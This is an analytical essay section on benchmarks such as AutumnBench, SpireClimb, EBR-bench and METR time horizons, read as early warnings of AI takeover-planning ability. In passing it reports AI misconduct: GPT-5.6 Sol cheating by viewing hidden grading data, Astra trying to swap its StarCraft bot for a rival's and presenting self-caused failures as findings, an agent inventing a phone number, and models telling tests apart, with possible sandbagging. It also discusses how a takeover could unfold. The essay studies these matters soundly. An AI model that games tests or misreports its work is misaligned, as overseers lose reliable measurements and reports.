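### AutumnBench

AutumnBench tests more directly whether a system has learned how an environment works. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built 43 small grid worlds, including imitations of plant growth and sandcastles as well as versions of arcade and strategy games. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. The player first explores without a goal or a score, for as long as it likes, and can reset the world at any time. It then takes a test in one of three forms:

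- **Masked-frame prediction.** The player watches a sequence of events with parts of the grid hidden towards the end, and chooses from six options what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
- **Change detection.** One of the world's rules changes while the player is acting, and the player must identify the moment when it changed. A late answer earns part of the score, and one that is too early earns nothing.
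- **Planning.** The player must bring part of the grid into a target pattern, and can no longer reset.

Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 problems. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They used the 80th percentile of those attempts as the human score, so it represents a good, attentive player rather than the average participant. The overall human score was 90.2%. The first models they tested were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B, each with one attempt per problem. The best of these, o3, scored 27.5%.

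Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 39.9%, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on masked frames and only 19.8% on change detection. The planning score is less impressive than it looks because some of the goals clearly require no understanding. A program that acts at random reaches the planning goals with an average probability of 40% if it gets 1,000 steps, and it always succeeds in nine of the worlds. The models probably used far fewer steps, so the 40% isn't directly comparable with the 55.8%.

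People and models also explored differently. People reset every world at least once, then tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as an experimenter would to test the effect of one change. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. It still triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules at least once, compared with 92.5% for people, so it had seen most of what it needed. In the masked-frame tests, models sometimes recognised that an observation contradicted a rule they had inferred but still used the rule.

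A low score doesn't prove that a system lacks a world model. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact code of every world, and so a perfect world model. It used that model crudely, for instance by searching for plans only up to ten steps ahead, and did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of problem.

The measured gap between people and AI may be out of date. Opus 4.6 also failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3, which newer models have since mastered. Nobody appears to have published AutumnBench results for Astra or other models of its generation. The harness may have affected the published scores too. The prompts told models that they could see only recent states and should keep notes, but the paper describes them as receiving their full history.

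### Questions about changed rules

The Manhattan detours forced the network off its planned route but kept the street map and rules it had trained on. Changing the map would better distinguish simulation from memorisation. For example, a tester could tell the system that a bridge has closed and, before it has made any journeys under the new conditions, ask which of its usual routes still work and how long the alternatives would take. A system that can do counterfactual simulation would change that one fact in its world model and recalculate the results, while one that relies on memorised routes would need new experience of every journey that used the bridge.

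Change detection in AutumnBench does part of this. To notice that a rule has changed, a player has to know what the old rule would have led to, but never has to work out what follows from the new one. *ExplorationBench* (2026) comes closer. Its worlds follow rules that conflict with what a model would normally expect. The model chooses its own experiments, then has to solve unseen tasks.

Testers should also check, using people or a conventional planner, that the problems before and after the change are about equally difficult. Otherwise, a system may do worse only because the new problems are harder. The questions should also reach far enough ahead for the change to matter. In the giant game of Connect Four, two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test that covers only the next move would miss the difference.

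Developers could train for this too, as they can with look-alike ARC puzzles, so testers would have to keep some kinds of change secret. But as the changes and goals become more varied, habit becomes a less plausible explanation for success. In environments that meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, habits that worked for all these changes and goals would have to contain as much information as a world model.

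## Full-length games, including games released after training

Most people who solve an ARC-AGI-3 game do so in about eight minutes, while commercial games last for hours or days. The player of a commercial game makes hundreds or thousands of choices and manages supplies that run out, and early mistakes affect the rest of the game. A takeover attempt could similarly fail because of something the planner did on the first day.

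The card game Slay the Spire is a good example. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) describes the sequel, in which the player draws a hand of cards and has limited energy to play them. Between fights, the player chooses a path on a branching map and adds cards to the deck. A player who dies has to start again. In a hard early fight, the player loses health but can earn a better reward, and may need an hour of play to find out whether the trade was worth it.

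A model may also finish a famous game by following advice it read in training, so it matters how new the game was to the model. Pokémon is decades old and has many guides. Slay the Spire 2 came out after developers had finished training some of the models that played it. The board game Earthborne Rangers is so obscure that people have written little useful advice about it.

### Pokémon with less and less help

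In the early Pokémon games, the player explores a large map, trains creatures and wins eight badges before a final series of battles. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in Pokémon Red. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer.

The model relied heavily on Zhang's harness, which turned the game's memory into text, kept a map of everywhere the model had been, and let the model call on helpers with special instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Zhang also kept improving the harness during the run, which took 813 hours. A second run, in which he did not change the harness, took about half as long.

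By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in what OpenAI calls a vision-only harness. The model had to work out what was happening by looking at the screen. A little over a year earlier, a model had finished a Pokémon game with much more help.

These were streamed runs of different games in different harnesses, so they can't show how fast the models improved. They are also weak evidence of novel planning, because written guides describe the whole route through the game. They do show persistence, since a model has to keep track of its goal over thousands of steps and get itself unstuck. Mistakes in Pokémon also have mild consequences, as a player who loses a battle only loses some money and returns to the last place they healed.

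Not every later demonstration has used less help. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. It played without seeing the screen, using the server's network traffic and database files, which contain exact information that an ordinary player has to find by looking around.

### Slay the Spire 2 and what carried over from the first game

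If a game comes out after a model's training cutoff, the training data can't include a guide to it. Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, after the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, in which the model beat one of the game's daily challenges. The game randomises these challenges, so the model couldn't have memorised a winning sequence of moves either.

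One win is weak evidence of how often the model would win. If a model wins 10% of its games, someone who lets it play ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one win ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). People are also more likely to share a win than a loss.

The release date also does less to rule out prior knowledge than it seems to, because the game is a sequel. Randall argues in *After close to 140 hours with it* that it feels like a proper sequel, but his PC Gamer colleague Robin Valentine had thought it closer to a remake. A model trained on years of discussion about the first game can already use the lessons that a small deck can be better than a large one, and that a deck that wins early fights may be too weak for later ones. The new cards have their effects printed on them, so the model has to work out how they combine, but it doesn't have to discover the effects themselves, as it would have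 to discover the rules in ARC-AGI-3.

Human experts also seem to have benefited from the overlap. Bayjinger, who writes a newsletter about games, conservatively estimates that strong players already win at least 60% of their runs at the sequel's highest difficulty.

The research group Epoch AI has since measured win rates in both games with a benchmark called SpireClimb, in which the model has to click on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Leading models could barely beat the first game a few months earlier, according to *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026). The table combines figures for language models and top humans from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) with results for two programs that others built specifically for these games.

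| Player | First game, base difficulty | First game, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 20% | – |
| Top human players (estimates) | – | 85% | about 95% |
| Amber Eye (specialised) | – | 90% | – |
| AlphaDefect (specialised) | – | – | 80% |

Astra won more often in the sequel, which it knew less about, but Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the first game's. Human results allow a rough correction for this. Top players' odds of winning rise from about 6 to 1 in the first game to 19 to 1 in the sequel, a factor of 3.4. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its runs in the sequel. It won 35%, which suggests that unfamiliarity lowered its win rate only slightly. However, the human players also had less experience of the sequel, and general knowledge that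 carries over may have made up for much of what Astra hadn't read.

The protection also weakens over time, because guides to the sequel have been accumulating since March and newer models may have trained on them. Mantell and Stewart say only that models know less about the sequel than about the first game. A late release date gives no protection if a model can search the web while it plays.

The two specialised programs show how well a program can learn to play one game through practice alone. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a neural network that began with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games on a desktop computer in a month. It then won 90 of 100 test games with one character at the hardest setting, examining up to 262,000 positions before each move. Kaneko (2026) reports in *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* that AlphaDefect learned from 14.2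 billion decisions and also looks ahead. Both programs are very good at counterfactual simulation, but only in the game they practised. By Chollet's measure, they would count as less intelligent than Astra, which wins far less often but also writes software and plays many other games.

Language models playing at the hardest setting seem to have trouble with long-term trade-offs. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a study in which several models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, struggled in the second half of the first *Slay the Spire* because they had played too safely. A player who avoids every early risk keeps more health but misses the rewards needed for later fights. The models could apparently judge immediate danger better than the danger of being unprepared later.

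### Earthborne Rangers: ten attempts, of which two count

Slay the Spire tests how well a model plays, while Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves with experience. EBR-bench uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play that part. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model normally plays it ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the score is the better of the last two. The model gets the rulebook but must discover which 21 objectives earn points. It can take notes, which are its main way of keeping details that would otherwise be lost in compaction, the automatic summarising of long conversations.

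The game punishes careless planning through a rule called fatigue. Obstacles and hostile creatures remove cards from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. If a player draws one card per round and loses another $f$ to fatigue, the deck lasts about

$$\frac{24}{1+f} \text{ rounds}$$

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026) reports that an expert human lost 0.6 cards per round, which allows 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, which allows fewer than 8 rounds. Random play loses 3.5, which allows about 5. The models often chased objectives and ignored the creatures that were wearing them down.

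That report, from 1 July 2026, found no improvement even over 30 playthroughs. The models also explored very little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the choice of deck can double the highest score a player can reach. Yet each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games. A guide by an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 extra objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more. Ou and Burnham concluded that AI systems remained fairly limited by what their training had covered.

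Epoch AI then recruited 15 people to play through a similar text interface, and 13 stayed long enough to be included. Epoch AI offered a bonus for a score of 10 or more, which it labelled "better than AI". The best human reached all 21 objectives.

The label was soon out of date. By late September, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It exploited one card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without working out its full potential.

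Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure general skill at the game and how well models learn it. For recent models, the leaderboard now uses results from games played under the ban. Epoch AI says that leading models do better on average than the median human and occasionally match the best. The human comparison group is small, and the benchmark's creators found most of its members through their own contacts.

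The ban makes sense for that purpose, but the score with the card allowed may be more relevant to takeover risk. A system planning a takeover would have no reason to work through every obstacle if it found one action that let it bypass most of them. Epoch AI plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as well, so it could see whether they find such shortcuts.

Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and must do its best from the start. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

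The test itself may have caused part of the earlier failure. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, praised the game but concluded that the models could probably have learned more with a different setup. Triggering compaction earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most leading models now gain from practice. The auditors also found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of trivial anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to make the models tidy their notes because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

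Epoch AI says there is little useful advice online about this version of the game, so Astra probably learned to exploit the card by reasoning about it and playing. Its developers may still have trained it on similar board games.

Less than three months after a report that models don't learn from this game, a model got perfect scores, and change that fast is a problem for an early warning. Ou and Burnham also point out that tests before release are less reassuring if a system can learn on the job, because it may acquire a dangerous ability after release. EBR-bench gives some idea of how quickly that could happen, though the models it tests practise on a game they can restart, with a clear score and no penalty for the first eight failures.

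### Opponents who also plan

Like the patrols in ARC-AGI-3, the creatures in these games follow fixed rules. Planning is harder against a rival who is also planning.

Suppose someone wants to keep the commuter from reaching the harbour and can block either the bus or the tram, but not both. If she always takes the bus, this rival blocks the bus. If she chooses at random each evening, she gets through half the time whatever the rival does, and no plan can guarantee her more. In LeCun's notation, the next state now depends on the opponent's action $b_t$ as well as her own:

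$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, b_t)$$

Even with perfect knowledge of the city, she can't predict $b_t$ from that knowledge alone, because the rival is trying to predict $a_t$. She also needs a model of the rival, including what the rival believes about her.

Specialised AI systems have played full-length games well for years. In 2019, Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker. It learned by playing against copies of itself and varied its play so that opponents couldn't infer its cards from its bets.

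Meta's Cicero (2022) had a task closer to a takeover, because it had to win people's support. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets at the same time. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose its moves, while a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. An AI would need similar skills in the takeover Kokotajlo describes, in which it advises one side in a war between human factions.

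Both systems faced a familiar kind of contest. Pluribus could practise against itself as much as its designers wanted, and Cicero learned from tens of thousands of recorded human games. Nobody has a comparable record of attempts to seize control from modern governments, and a simulation of such an attempt could be only as accurate as its assumptions about how people react.

There is less evidence about general-purpose models. Kaggle's Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models, and OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Such a tournament only ranks the models against each other, so the winner could still be a weak player by human standards. Chess is also one of the most thoroughly documented games.

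StarCraft is a war game in which players build armies in real time and can see only part of the map. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, reports on a three-way contest in October 2026 in which Astra had its own bot, a program that plays the game. When the bot struggled, Astra tried to swap it for a rival bot that a human had written. This single incident gives no reason to think that Astra is good at StarCraft, but it does show a model responding to a losing position by looking for a way around the contest. A table of wins and losses wouldn't reveal that, so testers who want to know how a system behaves when it meets resistance would need to read the record of what it tried.

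People who noticed a real takeover attempt could also resist in ways that no game allows. A Diplomacy player who sees an attack coming can only move the same pieces as before, but these people could cut the power, disconnect networks or do something the planner had never considered. They would have less practice than Cicero's opponents, who knew Diplomacy, because no government has ever had to defend itself against an AI takeover, and the planner would only have to do better than the people it actually faced.

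## Long real-world tasks: METR's time horizon and tests of judgment

A takeover would resemble a long practical project more than a game. A game has fixed rules and ends with a score, and a player who loses can usually start again. Practical work is often less structured. An engineer fixing a slow website, for example, must find out what is slow, decide how fast is fast enough, and avoid breaking anything else.

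The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. By November 2026, the press was reporting horizons of about a working week at a 50% success rate. The same generation of models did much worse on tasks that required judgment.

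### From human timings to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method in detail. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours long.

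Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The people doing them start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, $p$, on a task that takes a person time $t$:

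$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t = h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of $t$, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten to twenty.

METR's first estimate for GPT-5, in August 2025, was a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points fix the whole curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so

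$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(137/25)} = \frac{1.39}{2.45} \approx 0.56$$

which is close to the average of roughly 0.6 given in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With this slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. GPT-5's predicted chance on an eight-hour task is 26%.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The right-hand column of this table applies GPT-5's slope to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

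| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7 hours 18 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute | about 9 minutes |

Only the first two figures for GPT-5 are METR's. The others are extrapolations, and METR does not claim to measure a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, even a perfect model would score 98%.

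The bottom row is still a useful corrective. Epoch AI made a similar point in an earlier essay, estimating that requiring higher reliability could shrink a one-hour horizon to less than six minutes. A planner with only one attempt would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

At its 50% horizon, a model may also succeed reliably at some tasks and fail reliably at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon partly depends on which tasks METR happened to include. It measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can keep working. When AI systems succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

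### A firm trend and loose numbers

In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The new estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measure. The larger collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Including them raises the horizons by 28–47%, because successful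 times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat region is also a reason to distrust the extrapolation to 99%, which uses a single smooth curve for the whole range.

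The rate of growth is more reliable. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Using the larger collection of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The acceleration depends partly on the choice of tasks, but it surprised even people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated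 AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too low in early March, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models could do all but a few of the tasks, and without failures the curve can't show where success stops. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the collection nearly saturated in February, and METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

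### How cheating spoiled a measurement

The next difficulty was that models cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to see hidden information about how a program would mark its work.

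METR then had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the long tasks determine where the curve falls. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

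Counting cheating as failure measures the time horizon for work the model did properly, but a model that cheated may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model could pass, which is weak evidence of whether it could do the same work without access to the answers.

Neither treatment of cheating is clearly right for judging takeover risk. A system that planned a takeover would not respect rules, so skill at finding flaws in its surroundings is relevant, as when Astra exploited a single card in Earthborne Rangers. But the flaws in test environments often don't exist outside tests. Reporting separately how often and how cleverly a model cheats would be more informative.

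When its measurement failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That inference was reasonable, but it depended on the assumption that progress had continued at roughly the usual pace, and an early warning is most valuable when that assumption is wrong.

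METR was somewhat reassured by how open the cheating was. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this behaviour, the company would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models might only have learned to avoid detection. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds. A model that deliberately did badly on the capability tests would make its measured time horizon too short rather than too long.

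### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focused on abilities that could speed up AI research, and acknowledged in the full title that these are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

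The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand. The working-week figure is also approximate, because the new long tasks again depend partly on estimated human times, and even for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was much shorter, the upper end of the interval was twelve times the lower end.

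Still, time horizons are clearly getting longer. A 40-hour horizon would be more than 17 times as long as GPT-5's original one from a little over a year earlier. Even if the true figure were only 20 hours, it would exceed the range in which METR considered its previous tasks reliable.

Models did poorly on tasks that required judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

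Designing a good test is somewhat like planning against an opponent. The designer has to imagine how a system might score well without the ability being tested, then change the test to prevent that. A program can't easily check this kind of counterfactual simulation, because nobody knows whether a test is useful until people have used it or thought hard about it.

But a result of zero doesn't show how far the models are from succeeding. The best ordinary language models had also scored close to zero on Mystery Blocksworld, shortly before o1-preview solved half the problems. If METR's researchers rated the designs on a scale and published how the ratings changed from one model to the next, the ratings would give a better early warning than a count of useful designs. It would also help to compare the models' designs with first attempts by people, because many human proposals for new tests aren't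 useful either.

### Office work and research tasks

Epoch AI tests judgment more directly by giving models the work of its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to gather the context and use the necessary tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standards it applies to people. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand it over to the model.

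In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say that all of those outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted them. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involved judgment or learning a style from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

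One of Astra's mistakes bears directly on planning. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra had discovered the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games, but here it did not check whether the limit it had set caused the failures. In the games, a wrong theory soon leads to a wrong prediction, but nothing in the experiment corrected the mistake.

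Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. The tasks all come from one small research organisation, whose staff also judge the results, so the scores may not apply to other jobs. The scores may also understate progress over time, because dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

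OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers a much larger amount of real work. It reports that the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These numbers are far below what METR's curve would suggest. With GPT-5's slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete 89% of three-hour tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two organisations measure time. METR's times are for newcomers, who may need several days for something that an OpenAI researcher who knows the project could do in three hours. The rest may come from unclear instructions, results that are hard to check, and the difficulty of working in a large existing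 system. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In an earlier METR study, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed such tests.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers have responded by testing models on a few real projects instead of hundreds of short tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that standard benchmarks can either overstate or understate what a system can do. If testers can specify a task precisely enough to mark it automatically, developers can also train for it, which inflates scores. A capable system may also fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) or a limit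 on how often it may use a website.

In an open-world evaluation, a system works on a long task, usually in a real setting with real users or services. People may step in when it gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, and afterwards they read the record of its work closely. The purpose is to find out what the system can do at its best. Kapoor and colleagues consider this more useful for early warning than an average score, because an ability that appears today only under favourable conditions may soon be common.

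For their own first experiment, they asked an AI agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the app was the easy part and cost about \$25. The agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about \$1,000, and 97.5% of that went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished the review.

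The agent invented a phone number for the review process and, without being told to save money, found a cheaper way to do its checking. The record of the run included both details, which a simple "succeeded" would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before they published it, and warned that app stores should prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

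The method has serious limits. One success doesn't show how often a system would succeed, and one attempt each isn't enough to rank two models. The same task may be easier in a later test, because the system can find accounts of earlier attempts online. The records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss something important. Human help can make a system look more independent than it is, unless testers document every intervention.

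Focusing on best performance can reveal an ability relevant to takeover before the average score shows it. But a person who solves a CAPTCHA or recovers a password for the system removes the kind of obstacle that could ruin a real takeover attempt, and a system acting against its operators could not ask them for help.

### Familiar work done for longer

A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a greater ability to make novel plans. METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. For example, a thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

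Long tasks require a system to stay coherent, but not necessarily to plan far ahead. Someone debugging a program can try a change and run the tests, and they need to plan only one step ahead if each result points to the next step. A planner attempting a sudden takeover would get much less of this feedback, at least once it had begun to act openly.

The time a task takes people also depends on more than its difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to call Amundsen's voyage three-fifths as hard. Similarly, two software tasks that each take a person 40 hours count equally towards a time horizon, even if one takes that long because it involves a lot of routine work and the other because it depends on an idea that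 nobody has had before.

Language models have a particular advantage at routine work. METR says they are fast partly because they look up fewer things and can often write code in one go. A freelancer may spend most of a day reading the documentation of an unfamiliar tool, whereas a model may know it from training. The task is then mostly recall for the model, so a horizon based on human time makes it look harder than it was.

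Some of the most impressive open-world projects were of this type. The researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a computer can execute. The project cost about \$20,000, and the compiler could compile Linux, a very large operating system. But people have written C compilers for decades, textbooks explain how, and the agents could test their compiler on existing programs. The App Store experiment was messier, but many developers had already followed Apple's procedure. Fewer tasks are both messy and novel than one might expect.

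Long tasks still involve some novel planning. No one can compile Linux by copying a textbook, and small decisions early in the project restrict what is possible later. Even when every component is familiar, the right order for a particular system may not be. Similarly, the commuter making a journey with thirty connections knows the rules, but nobody has shown her the route.

Testers could separate the two by varying how familiar a task is while keeping the amount of work the same. For example, they might ask a model to write a compiler for an invented language with unusual rules and a C compiler of similar size, then compare the results. If a model's horizon were 40 hours for familiar projects and two hours for invented ones, most of the recent growth would reflect persistence and knowledge. If the two horizons were close, the time horizon would be a much better sign of the ability to make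 novel plans. METR's published horizons combine both kinds of work, so they can't be used to tell which is the case.

### Is the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks growing?

A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked automatically and easily. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make rapid progress on such tasks, especially in mathematics and programming. In this method, a model practises on problems that a program can check, as in the training loop for ARC puzzles. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because people may not know for years whether the choice was good.

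In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they believe this is producing a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. METR's and Epoch AI's results fit this view, since both organisations found that models were better at work with clear criteria than at work that depended on judgment. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by how the models did on METR's open-ended tasks. If the gap keeps growing, AI systems could become very good at the technical parts of a takeover but remain poor at judging whether the whole plan would work.

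However, most of this evidence shows only that a gap exists. To show that it is growing, researchers would need comparable results for both kinds of task at two or more points in time.

OpenAI's figures come closest to this for real work. Suppose that METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope, also applies to OpenAI's research tasks, and that the typical task takes three hours. The 23% success rate in March then corresponds to a horizon of about 40 minutes, and the 46% rate in October to about two and a half hours. At that rate the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. This rough calculation suggests that models are much worse at everyday research than at METR's tasks but are improving almost as quickly.

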